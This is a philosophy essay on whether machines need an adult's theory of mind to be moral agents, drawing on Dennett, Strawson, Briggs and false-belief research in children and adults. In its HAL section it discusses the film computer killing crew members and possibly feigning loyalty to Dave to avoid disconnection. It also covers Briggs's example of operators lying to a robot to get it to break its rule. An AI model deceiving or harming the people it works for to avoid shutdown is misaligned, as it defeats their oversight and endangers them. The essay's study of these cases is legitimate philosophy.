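# Does a machine need an adult human's theory of mind to be a moral agent?

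## What the requirement says

A moral agent is a being that can be morally responsible for what it does, and so can deserve praise or blame. Most adult humans are moral agents, while infants and thermostats are not. Philosophers disagree about which machines, if any, could be moral agents, and they have proposed many tests. According to one, a machine is a moral agent only if it has the theory of mind of a developmentally normal adult. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants, feelings and intentions to others and to use them to predict how others will behave. This condition on machines is the requirement discussed here. Several of its words are ambiguous, and some versions of it are far easier to defend than others.

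### Agents, patients and blame

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent. McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, apply the distinction to robots. They argue that a robot that could suffer would have moral rights, but that this capacity alone would not make it accountable for anything. So the requirement does not settle how people ought to treat a machine that fails it.

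Moral responsibility also differs from causal responsibility. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) recalls a malfunctioning robotic arm that crushed a repairman to death against a milling machine at a Kawasaki plant in Japan in 1981. The arm caused the death, but it would be silly to resent the arm. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) likewise separates the question of whether an AI system's action caused an outcome from the question of whether the system deserves blame.

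Philosophers usually name two further conditions for blame, control and knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). In its example, John presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John lacked control if somebody shoved him against the button, and he lacked knowledge if he mistook it for a light switch. The knowledge condition has up to four parts, each of them disputed: John must be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and some alternative open to him. Ignorance does not always excuse him. If he walked past a sign that read "Caution: activates treadmill", most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault.

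The shove and the innocent mistake each give John an excuse, which blocks blame for one wrong act but leaves him open to blame for the next. A toddler who pressed the button would have an exemption, which means that she can't be blamed for anything, so it wouldn't matter what she believed about light switches. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists five conditions that philosophers have set on blame: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. The requirement is a claim about moral agency. A machine that fails the requirement has an exemption, whatever it did or knew.

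### Judging others and deserving blame

Being a proper target of blame is different from being able to judge others. A language model might judge who is culpable in a thousand stories of wrongdoing much as most people would, but that would not settle whether the model could itself do anything culpable.

Much of the evidence in this area concerns only how people judge others. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* reports that people assign blame in two steps. They look for whoever caused the harm, and then they consider that agent's mental state. Theory of mind therefore plainly matters for the person assigning blame, but the requirement is about the agent being blamed and needs a separate argument. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) has the same limit. It compares how readily people attribute blame and wrongness to humans, artificial agents and corporations. This is evidence about whom people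 blame, but blaming an agent does not make it guilty, just as being tried for murder in European courts did not make pigs guilty.

Another claim that sounds like the requirement is that machines need theory of mind to behave well. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs shows that even in a simple task, people can trick a morally sensitive machine into wrongdoing unless it has sophisticated cognitive faculties. That is a good reason to build such faculties, but it does not show that a machine must have them to be blameworthy, or that having them is enough.

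Judging and deserving blame may not be entirely separate. *Beyond Personhood* cites the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that an agent incapable of normative judgments cannot be responsible. If they are right, an agent must be able to make some normative judgments to deserve blame, though that ability would not be enough. The judgments that matter most would presumably be those an agent makes about its own options.

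### Theory of mind in one kitchen

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a false-belief task, which checks whether someone can predict how a person with a mistaken belief will act. *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026) retells a classic version from 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is outside, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The person being tested has to predict where Maxi will look when he comes back for his chocolate.

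Maxi will look in the blue cupboard. To reach that answer, one has to set aside where the chocolate is, work out where Maxi last saw it, conclude that he still believes it is there, and predict that he will act on that belief. Someone who answers "green" has only said where the chocolate is. The test only works if Maxi is wrong, because if he knew where the chocolate was, anyone else who knew could predict where he would look without considering his beliefs. Most people over the age of four or five answer correctly.

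Apperly and colleagues, who call the ability mindreading, point out that the story makes the listener's task easier. Maxi might know that his mother prefers to keep food in the green cupboard, in which case he could sensibly look there first. Listeners ignore this possibility because they are familiar with this kind of story. In real life, nobody has ruled out such alternatives in advance. Using the concepts of belief and desire well therefore takes more than having them, and adults who all have them still differ persistently in how well they use them.

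One attribution can also contain another. "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard" is a first-order attribution. "His mother knows that Maxi thinks it is in the blue cupboard" is second-order. "Maxi hopes his mother believes that he thinks it is in the blue cupboard" is third-order. Philosophers use the term "higher-order intentionality" for having mental states about mental states. Anyone who makes even the first-order attribution has it, because she has a belief about Maxi's belief.

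Ordinary conversation may involve more higher-order theory of mind than it seems to. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) draws on Paul Grice's account of meaning, in which a speaker intends her listener to recognise that she intends him to respond. On this account, even a remark as plain as "pass the salt" involves three nested mental states. Grice's account is one theory among several, but if it is right, a being that truly converses already has higher-order theory of mind.

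### The thesis and its readings

The requirement states a necessary condition for moral agency, not a sufficient one. If it is true, a machine without an adult human's theory of mind is not a moral agent, but a machine with one may not be a moral agent either. It could understand everyone around it perfectly and still not be fairly blamed, because it had no control over what it did. A single machine that could fairly be blamed despite a poor grasp of minds would refute the requirement.

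The thesis has no canonical author. The nearest early statement is Dennett's claim that higher-order intentionality is necessary for moral responsibility, but his condition includes nothing about adults or normality. McLaughlin and Rose come closer. They think that a moral agent needs higher-order intentional states together with a mental sophistication "that we normally find only in normal human beings past a certain age". They also go further than the requirement, because they think these abilities would be enough to make a robot a moral agent. Ward counts theory of mind as a necessary condition for being a person. That does not automatically make it necessary for moral agency, because Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person.

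Most of the debate about artificial moral agency is about capacities other than theory of mind. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) sorts the debate into two camps. The accommodating camp thinks that a sufficiently complex machine could have the rationality, interactivity and normative judgment that moral agency requires. The sceptics say that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding, intentionality or the ability to act for reasons. Theory of mind appears on neither list by name, though one could argue that moral understanding presupposes it. The readings of the requirement differ on how much theory of mind moral understanding presupposes. The accident in the gym shows the difference.

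| Reading | What the agent must grasp | What John must grasp about Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | That others have wants and feelings | That she does not want a broken arm |
| Middle | False beliefs and beliefs about beliefs as well, enough to understand blame directed at it | That she wrongly believes the treadmill will stay off, and that she will think he knew this |
| Strong | Whatever a typical adult grasps about other minds, about as reliably | That her "Nice work, John", from the floor, is not praise |

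In *Moral Agency*, a thesis about humans and animals, Nailer (2022) defends two accounts close to the weak and middle readings. Basic moral agency, as he calls it, requires the ability to have desires about others' mental states, such as a desire that someone else not suffer. Flexible moral agency requires metarepresentation, the ability to recognise a representation as a representation. Nailer thinks an agent needs metarepresentation to guide its behaviour by moral reasons, and so to justify what it does and to become better. He also defends different responses to the two kinds of agent. For a basic agent, he defends blame only as a negative attitude, without claiming that one ought to punish. How much theory of mind an agent needs may therefore depend on what one proposes to do to it.

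Typical adults differ in how well they read minds, and there is no obvious scale for ranking them. This is a difficulty for the strong reading but not for the other two. Apperly and colleagues argue that success in mindreading takes more than accuracy, because the evidence about what someone thinks nearly always fits several answers. A good mindreader picks the answer that other people would recognise as plausible and appropriate. If that is correct, matching a typical adult partly means sharing a community's habits of interpretation, and a machine might fall short just because it is an outsider.

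### Performance or mechanism

Any of these readings can go with either of two standards for having the ability. Under the performance standard, a machine must do what an adult can do, by whatever internal process. Under the mechanism standard, it must also represent minds internally in the right way.

Suppose that one program records what Maxi has seen and works out his belief from that, while another has learned from thousands of similar stories and gives the usual answer. Both answer "blue". The second program fails the mechanism standard, but it may fail the performance standard too. If the cupboards had glass doors, Maxi would see the chocolate when he came in, and the program might still answer "blue". The standards conflict only over a program that gives the adult's answer however the story changes, but has nothing inside it that represents what Maxi believes.

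The conflict resembles an older one about belief. Ward explains that dispositionalists judge whether an AI system believes something by how it is disposed to act, while representationalists judge by whether it has certain internal representations. Dennett is closer to the performance side, since he thinks that ascribing a belief means interpreting a pattern of behaviour, without any commitment about the internal mechanism. Sullins is also closer to that side, since one of his conditions is that the robot behave in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent. At the other extreme, *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) describes the view that artificial entities have no internal mental states and that human-like behaviour can never make up for this. Someone who holds that view will think every machine fails the mechanism standard, whatever its test scores.

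### What the wording leaves open

"Developmentally normal" could mean statistically typical. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes a line in this spirit: "An average adult human is a full ethical agent." On this reading, if people everywhere became worse at reading each other, a machine could become a moral agent without changing. The phrase could instead mean free of disorder. A tactless man with no diagnosis would then count as normal, and the standard would depend on where clinicians draw the line. Neither meaning applies literally to a machine, which has no childhood development. The phrase makes most sense as a measure of ability, however the machine acquired it, much as "horsepower" measures power without implying a horse. But the statistical or clinical meaning is still needed to set the level of ability required.

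The requirement also leaves unclear whether the agent must use the capacity in the act or only possess it. Philosophers have a closely parallel dispute over the knowledge condition. Some think a wrongdoer must have the relevant beliefs consciously in mind at the time. Others think dormant beliefs are enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their example of a babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food. The babysitter seems blameworthy even though she didn't think of the allergy at the time. If only conscious beliefs counted, people could also escape blame by taking care not to think about what they know.

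The same reasoning favours taking the requirement here to mean having the ability, whether or not the machine uses it. If the requirement meant use, a machine that could model the people it harms but didn't would escape blame for that reason alone. Possession also fits the idea of an exemption, which depends on what kind of being something is, not on what it did on a particular occasion. But possession is less clear for machines than for babysitters because, as Ward notes, a language model's abilities can vary with how a question is phrased.

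Finally, the requirement is stated for machines, but McLaughlin and Rose give a reason to think that it must hold for everyone else too. On their view, two beings cannot differ in moral status unless they differ in mental abilities, and a robot with the right abilities would be accountable in whatever sense normal adults are. Anyone who wants a special rule for machines has to justify it by something other than mental ability. Caution is a reason to ask for more evidence that a machine has the ability, since people have less right to take its understanding for granted than a human stranger's, but it is not a reason to require more of the ability itself. If the requirement holds for everyone, one blameable human who lacks a typical adult's theory of mind is enough to refute it.

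## Deep Blue and HAL: why blame might require understanding other minds

HAL is the computer that runs the spaceship in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It kills one astronaut outside the ship and three more in hibernation, and the survivor, Dave, disconnects it. In his essay on whether HAL committed murder, Dennett starts from the legal idea of *mens rea*, or a guilty mind, which can consist of a purpose, a belief or negligence. It does not require emotion, so a court could convict even the unemotional Mr Spock of *Star Trek*. Dennett thinks many computer programs already have simple purposes and beliefs. If blame required nothing more, some machines of the 1990s would have been candidates for blame, so he looks for what they lacked.

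### What Deep Blue lacked

In 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of a match. Dennett insists that Deep Blue, not its designers, won the game. None of the designers found the winning moves. At one point, with Kasparov attacking its king, Deep Blue took a stray pawn away from the attack, which no human player watching would have dared to do. Dennett calls Deep Blue an intentional system, meaning that one can predict and explain its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It therefore gets the credit for the win. But it can't do anything blameworthy, because it can only play chess and can't cheat.

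Perhaps Deep Blue lacks only the opportunity to make moral choices, and Dennett considers what would happen if it had more. A human grandmaster might throw a game to save a life or keep a promise, and people might blame one who refused. To face a choice like that, Deep Blue would need far more information about the world and a way to divide its attention among many projects. It would also have to notice its own bad habits of thought. That takes higher-order intentionality (beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires), which Dennett calls "a necessary precondition for moral responsibility". He sees little sign of it in Deep Blue. The program never searches the same branch of moves twice, but its designers fixed that policy in advance. Deep Blue cannot question the policy, discuss the themes of its own play or criticise the settings that guide its search.

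These examples all concern a machine's understanding of its own mind, whereas theory of mind is an understanding of other people's. A machine could monitor itself very well without knowing that Kasparov wanted to win. Dennett's remarks about Deep Blue therefore support requiring self-knowledge for moral agency, but a further argument is needed to show that theory of mind is required too.

HAL's lines in the film are mostly about HAL itself. When it says "I don't think I've ever seen anything quite like this before", it is noticing that something is new to it, which Dennett thinks requires a much better organised memory than simple conditioning does. It also has a suspicion about the mission that it can't get rid of. Only one of the speeches Dennett quotes clearly involves somebody else's mind. HAL tells Dave, "I've still got the greatest enthusiasm and confidence in the mission", and says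 it wants to help him. Dennett takes this as something between a sincere declaration and a desperate ploy, and he argues that a being capable of meaning it must also be capable of faking it. To fake it, HAL would have to want Dave to believe that HAL wants to help.

HAL's lines prove little by themselves. Dennett admits that programmers could have given HAL canned emotional phrases, and they could also have given it canned expressions of puzzlement or loyalty. His claim is about what HAL would be like if it meant what it said.

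### From reciprocity to self-consciousness

In an early draft of the HAL essay, Dennett cites the source of the precondition, his 1976 paper *Conditions of Personhood*, in which other minds matter much more. The paper lists six conditions for being a person in the moral sense, someone with rights and responsibilities. The first three are that a person is rational, has mental states that others can ascribe to them, and is someone towards whom others take a certain attitude. Together these amount to being an intentional system, and they are easy to meet. Even a potted ivy that grows round a corner "seeking" the light is a very low-grade intentional system. The other three conditions are reciprocity, verbal communication and self-consciousness, and each depends on the one before.

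Reciprocity means being able to treat others as intentional systems in turn. This takes second-order states, such as believing that somebody wants something. (Dennett counts the thinker's own state as the first order, so anyone who predicts where Maxi will look for his chocolate has a second-order belief.) Dennett thinks deception is the best evidence of such states, because a deceived person acts on his beliefs rather than on the facts. He gives the example of a dog that wanted the chair her master was sitting in. She scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have meant to give him a false belief, though she may only have learned that scratching brings him to the door. This simpler explanation would have been harder to maintain if she had tried something new, such as growling at the window.

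On Grice's account of meaning, verbal communication requires third-order intentions. Dennett gives an example that falls short of this. His daughter has broken some china, and he leaves the pieces lying around so that his wife will learn what happened. She will learn it whether or not she realises that he wanted her to, so he has not told her anything. To tell her, he must intend her to recognise what he intends. Dennett thinks people have such elaborate intentions unconsciously, which is why nobody is aware of them when phoning to say they will miss supper. However, *Going Dennettian about Gricean communication* reports that a number of theorists think Grice's account is too mentally demanding to be a good general model of human communication.

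Self-consciousness requires second-order attitudes directed at oneself, rather than a fourth order. Dennett borrows the idea of a second-order volition from Harry Frankfurt, who argued that persons can want to be moved by desires other than the ones that now move them. A smoker, for example, may want her desire for good health to override her desire to smoke. Dennett says that to bring this about, she has to argue with, threaten or bribe herself, much as she would another person. She must also be able to say what her motives are. This matters for responsibility because, on a view he takes from Elizabeth Anscombe, people who know what they are doing can give their reasons for it, so others can argue them out of it. He thinks it makes no sense to hold people responsible in matters where they cannot listen to reason.

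If this is right, it supplies the step missing in the case of Deep Blue. Self-criticism would be a social skill practised on oneself, and a machine could not have it without some understanding of others. One could object that a machine might change its own goals simply by editing a setting. Dennett has something like an answer in a footnote about people who could change their desires only by taking a pill. He does not count this as the right kind of self-control, because they would not be appealing to their own rationality. But this answer does not cover a machine that weighs reasons for and against a new goal without first having learned to argue with anyone. Dennett's account makes it seem natural that humans, who argue with each other from early on, learn self-criticism socially, but it does not show that this is the only way to learn it.

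### A modicum

Dennett thinks HAL would need a humanlike past, real or simulated, to give it "a necessary modicum of understanding or empathy about the human condition". He thinks a modicum is enough because many people are morally responsible "in spite of their obtuse inability to imagine themselves into the predicaments of others". A sexist's failure to see women as people, for example, does not excuse him.

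This is direct evidence against the strong reading, but it is weaker than it looks, because the sexist may understand women perfectly well when he wants to sell them something. In that case he has a typical adult's ability and doesn't use it. The strong reading concerns only whether he has the ability, so it is consistent with blaming him. Dennett calls the sexist's failure an inability, but the example would refute the strong reading only if the man really could not do better.

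Dennett's 1976 paper gives a different reason to doubt the strong reading. He treats being a person as an ideal that people only approximate, and he says that any "passing grade" would be arbitrary. People often need to set one in practice, and a typical adult's theory of mind is one possibility, but his argument gives no reason to choose that one.

### What the critics got right

Wilson (1984) argues in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood* that Dennett's conditions are both too weak and too strong. They are too strong because they exclude infants, the comatose and some mentally ill people, to whom others have serious obligations. Young gives a similar example in *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*. Jones is paralysed, deaf, blind and brain-damaged, and has no idea that anyone else exists, yet he has rights. But having rights only makes Jones a moral patient. Young adds that if people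 could read Jones's mind and found that he wanted to live, they might blame him for selfishly burdening his carers. This is hard to accept, since Jones can hardly be selfish towards people he doesn't know exist.

The charge of weakness is more serious. Wilson objects that Dennett lets the answer depend on what the observer is trying to do. Someone playing against a chess computer may find it useful to assume that the computer intends him to believe it plans one strategy while it plans another. That is a third-order intention, so Deep Blue does rather well from its opponent's point of view. An engineer who can follow the program doesn't need the assumption. Wilson also imagines a computer so advanced that it can explain its designer's behaviour mechanically, while she can only make sense of it as a reasoner and communicator. On Dennett's account, she would be right to treat the computer as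 a moral agent, and it would be right not to treat her as one.

Dennett appeals to parsimony, arguing that we should ascribe only the simplest mental states that account for the behaviour. Wilson answers that a sufficiently advanced psychology might explain humans without higher-order states too, in which case parsimony would exempt everybody from blame. He seems right that blame can't vary in this way, because two jurors with different interests should not both be correct when one convicts and the other acquits. But this is a problem for Dennett's theory of what it is to have a mental state. Someone can reject that theory and still accept the theory-of-mind requirement if she thinks there is a fact about whether a machine has theory of mind.

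Neither of Dennett's works argues step by step from the nature of blame to the need to understand other minds. Philosophers' work on blame suggests three ways to make that argument.

### The knowledge argument

The simplest argument applies the knowledge condition on blame to harm.

1. An agent deserves blame for hurting someone only if it knew, or should have known, that it might hurt someone.
2. An agent that cannot grasp that others have wants and feelings cannot know that it might hurt someone.
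3. It is false that an agent should have known something that it was unable to grasp.
4. So an agent that cannot grasp that others have wants and feelings never deserves blame for hurting someone.

Premise 3 needs an exception for agents who impaired their own understanding, for example by drinking, but that exception doesn't cover a machine that never had any understanding. If the argument is sound, it supports the weak reading for wrongs that consist in hurting someone.

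Young describes an apparent counterexample, a character named Grundy who thinks the world is full of hostile automata and sets out to destroy them. The automata are in fact human beings. Grundy has no beliefs about anyone's beliefs or desires, but Young finds it plausible that people would still hold him accountable, because "someone has to pay for his crimes". Young compares this with strict liability, under which an employer must compensate an injured worker without having intended any harm. The comparison weakens Young's case, because an employer can owe compensation without deserving any blame. If Grundy could not have known that his victims had minds, he resembles a man who burns down an empty-looking barn with no way of knowing that someone is asleep inside. People may also be inclined to blame Grundy because the word "hostile" suggests that he attributes intentions to his victims,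 which the story rules out.

A better objection is that an agent can know it is doing wrong without knowing that anyone will suffer. A machine might know that a certain movement breaks bones, and that breaking bones is forbidden, without knowing that this hurts anyone. On this view, we could still blame the machine for knowingly doing what is forbidden.

The reply is that someone can know a rule without knowing why breaking it matters. Suppose a guest knows that his hosts forbid stepping on the threshold of their house, but has no idea why, and steps on it anyway. He deserves some blame, and the obvious reason is that he knows his hosts mind. If he thought that nobody minded, and that the rule was like the one that bishops move diagonally, he would have done something like making an illegal move in chess. The machine is in that position with a rule against breaking people's bones, because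 it doesn't understand that anyone minds. Someone who thinks that breaking a moral rule is blameworthy whatever the agent understands about it will reject this reply, but must then explain why a chess program that made illegal moves would not be blameworthy too.

For some harms, the argument needs more than the weak reading. To know that reading a colleague's diary aloud will humiliate him, an agent has to know that he believes its contents are private and that he will mind what the listeners come to think of him. An agent with only a weak grasp of minds could deserve blame for breaking his arm but not for humiliating him. This doesn't lead to the strong reading, because an agent that couldn't have foreseen a subtle harm has an excuse for causing it but isn't thereby exempt from blame for everything else.

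### Strawson and the address argument

The other two arguments start from Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*. If someone treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but she will resent the contempt in a way that she won't resent the accident. Strawson uses the term reactive attitudes for resentment, gratitude and similar responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show. These attitudes rest on a demand that others show some degree of goodwill or regard. Someone has an excuse when his behaviour was compatible with meeting that demand. When he has an exemption, others suspend the demand and take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, seeing him as someone to manage, treat or train. They can still fight him or talk to him, but they can't quarrel or reason with him.

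As *Once More to the Limits of Evil* describes, many philosophers follow Strawson in working out when resentment is fitting and inferring from that what responsibility requires. Gary Watson used this method to argue that blame is an incipient form of communication, and Stephen Darwall and David Shoemaker have developed similar views. Macnamara's *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* sets out their shared argument, which concludes that moral agents need moral competence, an ability to appreciate moral considerations. A defender of the requirement that they also have a theory of mind has to add a premise about it (premise 4 below).

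1. A being is a moral agent only if it is a suitable target of blame.
2. Blame is a message to the wrongdoer that calls on it to acknowledge its fault.
3. A being is a suitable target of such a message only if it can respond as the message asks.
4. To acknowledge a fault in response to blame, a being must understand that someone believes it showed too little regard for others.
5. So a being is a moral agent only if it can understand other people's beliefs about its own attitudes.

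This would support the middle reading. John, who started the treadmill in the gym, has to understand that Mary thinks he didn't care whether she fell. If he did care, he also has to see that her belief is false, or he cannot tell deserved blame from a misunderstanding. Theory of mind may not be enough, though. On Macnamara's account, the typical way to acknowledge fault is to feel guilt and express it by making amends, so a machine that understood Mary's resentment perfectly but could not feel guilt would fail.

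T. M. Scanlon rejects premise 2. He points out that people often resent others without telling them, which he doesn't see as communication. He says that expressing blame to a wrongdoer who can't understand it may be pointless, but that this doesn't make the blame itself inappropriate. Macnamara answers by separating a message from the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it is in the garage, and private resentment could likewise be an unsent message.

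That is a good answer to the point about privacy, but it doesn't address the difference between blaming someone and judging that he deserves blame. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that people can judge someone blameworthy without blaming him. Suppose a man commits a cruel murder and falls into a permanent coma the next day. He can no longer acknowledge anything, but he still deserves blame. Defenders can reply that he only needed to be able to understand the demand for regard when he acted. This seems right, but it changes the argument. Understanding is now required because he must have been able to comply with the demand, and his ability to respond to blame afterwards matters only as evidence. Someone can comply with "don't hurt me" without knowing what anyone believes about his attitudes, so the revised argument may support only the weak reading.

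The address argument also has trouble with extremely evil people. The philosopher Robert H. Wallace describes Watson's own worry that Strawson's theory would exempt them from responsibility because their evil has taken them outside the moral community whose demands they would have to hear. Psychopaths, who reason well but seem to lack moral competence, raise a similar problem.

Even if every premise is true, the argument supports only the middle reading, that an agent must be able to understand blame when someone expresses it plainly. If John misses the sarcasm in "Nice work, John", Mary can tell him that she is angry because he didn't check whether anyone was on the treadmill. If he understands that, he can respond to her blame, and missing the sarcasm does not exempt him.

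### The ill-will argument

The remaining argument uses the part of Strawson's view about what people resent.

1. An agent deserves blame only if it showed ill will towards someone or disregard for her interests.
2. To show ill will is to want things to go badly for her, and to show disregard is to give too little weight to how things go for her.
3. An agent can do neither unless it can represent how things go for her, including what she wants and feels.
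4. So an agent that cannot represent others' wants and feelings never deserves blame.

This supports the weak reading, and it applies more widely than the knowledge argument, which is limited to hurting people. It also explains why it is odd to call Jones selfish. Premise 3 is about more than knowing what damages a person. Dennett reports that loggers in Maine say pines "don't like to get their feet wet", which is useful for predicting how pines will grow. Someone who knew about Mary only what the loggers know about pines could tell what would damage her, but not that she would mind.

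It is unclear whether a machine that can't represent Mary's interests can disregard them. It gives them no weight, which looks like complete disregard. Defenders can answer that a roof tile that falls on Mary also gives her interests no weight, yet doesn't disregard her, because only something capable of regard can fail to show it in the way that people resent. Negligence fits this answer, since a driver who never thinks about pedestrians deserves blame because she could have thought about them.

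This answer may assume what it should prove, since it builds a capacity to represent others into the meaning of "disregard". It has some independent support, because it is unfair to demand regard from something that cannot give it. But the ill-will argument then depends on the revised address argument, so the two do not count as separate evidence. They are already close in Michael McKenna's work. As Macnamara explains, McKenna holds that blaming someone without moral competence always misrepresents that person as having shown a kind of ill will they couldn't show.

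None of this requires an adult's accuracy about other minds. Suppose a man tries to humiliate a colleague by revealing that she writes poetry, and she is delighted. He misread her completely, but he still meant to harm her.

The strong reading doesn't follow even from the best extension of these arguments, which is that a machine living among adults would constantly face subtle demands, and that it is unfair to hold it to demands it mostly can't detect. The machine would have an excuse each time it missed a subtle demand, but it would still be fair to blame it when the demand was obvious. Only a machine that also missed obvious demands would begin to look exempt, and it would probably fail the middle reading or even the weak one.

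### A robot that people can fool

To show that machines need theory of mind to behave well, Briggs imagines a robot that takes spoken orders and whose only moral rule is not to knock down any tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who isn't there. When the robot refuses an order to knock it down, the operator says that the robot's sensor is broken and the tower is really green. The robot believes him and drives into the tower. A second version trusts its own sensors over the operator, but it knocks the tower down when he claims that the owner has given it to him. A third version stops believing the operator as soon as he orders something forbidden. Nobody can fool it, but it is useless to honest people, because a user who has forgotten which tower is which can't explain the mistake.

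The rule is sound and never changes, but the robot can't tell a liar from someone who has made a mistake. Briggs suggests that it should find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that his order would destroy the tower, and still wants the robot to go ahead. This means working out what he believes and wants. A robot that nobody ever lied to could follow its rule well enough without doing so.

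The robot that believed the lie about the owner would not deserve blame for the red tower even if it were a moral agent. A human assistant who had no reason to doubt the same lie would also be innocent, and the operator would be to blame. If the assistant fell for similar lies every week, people might blame him for being gullible. They could fairly blame the robot for that only if it could suspect a lie, which requires some understanding that people can try to make others believe what is false. But its gullibility would not excuse it for knocking down a tower that nobody had lied to it about.

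## Children and adolescents: what the word "adult" adds

Most ten-year-olds can tell a lie and suspect one. Suppose that Ben, who is ten, breaks a window with a football and tells his father that his sister Anna did it, hoping she will be punished. Many people would think Ben deserves some blame for the lie, though perhaps less than an adult who framed a colleague. If they are right, Ben is a moral agent, so either he already has an adult's theory of mind or moral agency doesn't require one, at least in humans.

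### What Ben already understands

Children seem to understand wanting before they understand being wrong. Wellman, Cross and Watson explain the difference in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (2001). A child can understand that Maxi wants his chocolate just by thinking of him as having an urge for something in the world, but to understand his mistake about where it is, she has to think of him as having an inaccurate picture of the world.

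Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who devised the Maxi story, tested children aged three to nine on two stories of this kind, according to PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. Later experiments gave conflicting results about three-year-olds, so Wellman and colleagues pooled 591 test conditions from 77 reports. Their main analysis found that children of two and a half answered wrongly more than 80% of the time. Children were right half the time at three years and eight months, and about three-quarters of the time a year later. Those under about three and a half did significantly worse than chance because they consistently said that Maxi would look where the chocolate really was, rather than guessing.

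Some psychologists think that confusing tests cause these errors. Wellman and colleagues found that some changes to the test helped. For example, the odds of a correct answer nearly doubled when someone moved the object as a trick. But these changes helped children of all ages about equally, so they don't explain why older children do better. What is developmentally normal for a four-year-old also depends partly on where she lives. At the same age, the odds of a correct answer were more than twice as high for Australian children as for American ones, and about one and a half times as high for American children as for Japanese ones.

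Young children also make mistakes about their own past beliefs. In one common task, a child opens a crayon box, finds sweets inside, and has to say what she thought was in it before she looked. Many three-year-olds say "sweets". Across 235 conditions, children were no better at reporting their own past false beliefs than at working out someone else's. This fits Dennett's suggestion that understanding oneself is closely connected to understanding others, but it doesn't show that either depends on the other, since both might require the same concept of belief. The result also means that a three-year-old who sits on a hat, mistaking it for a cushion, may be unable to give the ordinary excuse that she thought it was a cushion.

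Ben can do all this, and he can also make second-order attributions. When his father finds out about the lie, Ben has to understand that his father believes he meant to get Anna into trouble. Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore (2010), in *Online usage of theory of mind continues to develop in late adolescence*, say that children develop this kind of understanding at six or seven. They cite a 1985 study in which Perner and Wimmer asked children aged five to ten what John thinks Mary thinks. If that is right, Ben probably met the middle reading of the requirement about three years ago.

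Dumontheil and colleagues also mention studies suggesting that infants of 13 to 15 months understand false beliefs. If those studies are right, babies lack something else that blame requires, and understanding false beliefs is unlikely to explain the difference between babies and Ben. The requirement could still be correct, because it states only a necessary condition.

### The golf ball on the shelf

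Adults may still use their theory of mind more reliably than Ben does. Dumontheil and colleagues tested this with 177 girls and women aged 7 to 27. Each saw a picture of shelves divided into sixteen compartments. A man called the Director stood behind the shelves, where he couldn't see into five of the compartments, and told her which objects to move. If he said "Move the small ball left", the smallest ball she could see might be a golf ball hidden from him. He couldn't mean that one, so she should move the tennis ball, the smaller of the two he could see.

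In a second version, there was no Director, and participants had to ignore everything in compartments with a grey background. This made similar demands on memory and self-restraint but didn't require participants to consider anyone's point of view. Accuracy rose similarly in both versions from childhood to the mid-teens. After that, it differed by age only in the version with the Director, where girls aged 14 to 17 made more errors than women aged 19 to 27.

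The evidence for this late improvement is thin. It comes from 35 adolescents and 36 adults, all female. The difference between the two groups' error rates with the Director fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), although the age gap was significantly larger with the Director than without him (p = 0.03). The study also compared different people at each age instead of following the same girls as they grew up.

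Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't come from acquiring a new concept. Before the task began, every participant, including the seven-year-olds, correctly named an object that the Director couldn't see. When they took his view into account, they did so faster than they applied the rule about grey compartments. Dumontheil and colleagues therefore speculate that older participants may be more inclined to consider what someone else can see, rather than better at working it out.

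This makes the strong reading very hard to believe. If a moral agent must consider other people's views as reliably as an adult does, a sixteen-year-old girl who spends a month planning to frame her teacher for theft is exempt from blame because she would move the wrong ball slightly more often than her older sister. If a moral agent only needs the concepts that adults have, the girl qualifies, but Ben probably does too, and the word "adult" adds little to what a seven-year-old can do.

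### Adults who move the wrong object

Many of the women in the study also moved objects that the Director couldn't see. Earlier experiments had found the same thing. In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003), each participant hid an object in a bag, so she knew that the director didn't know what it was. The director then described an object they could both see, in words that happened to fit the hidden object better. Participants often thought he meant the hidden object, and some even tried to move the bag. They made this mistake even when they believed the director was wrong about what was in the bag. So adults who could easily have explained the director's false belief failed to take it into account when interpreting his words.

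Dumontheil (2019), in *Social cognition during adolescence*, reports a figure of 23% for first reaches towards the hidden object in this kind of task. Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer (2014) think psychologists have been too quick to assume everyone over six has mastered basic theory of mind. Few studies have tested this with tasks hard enough for older people, and those that have tested adults generally find errors.

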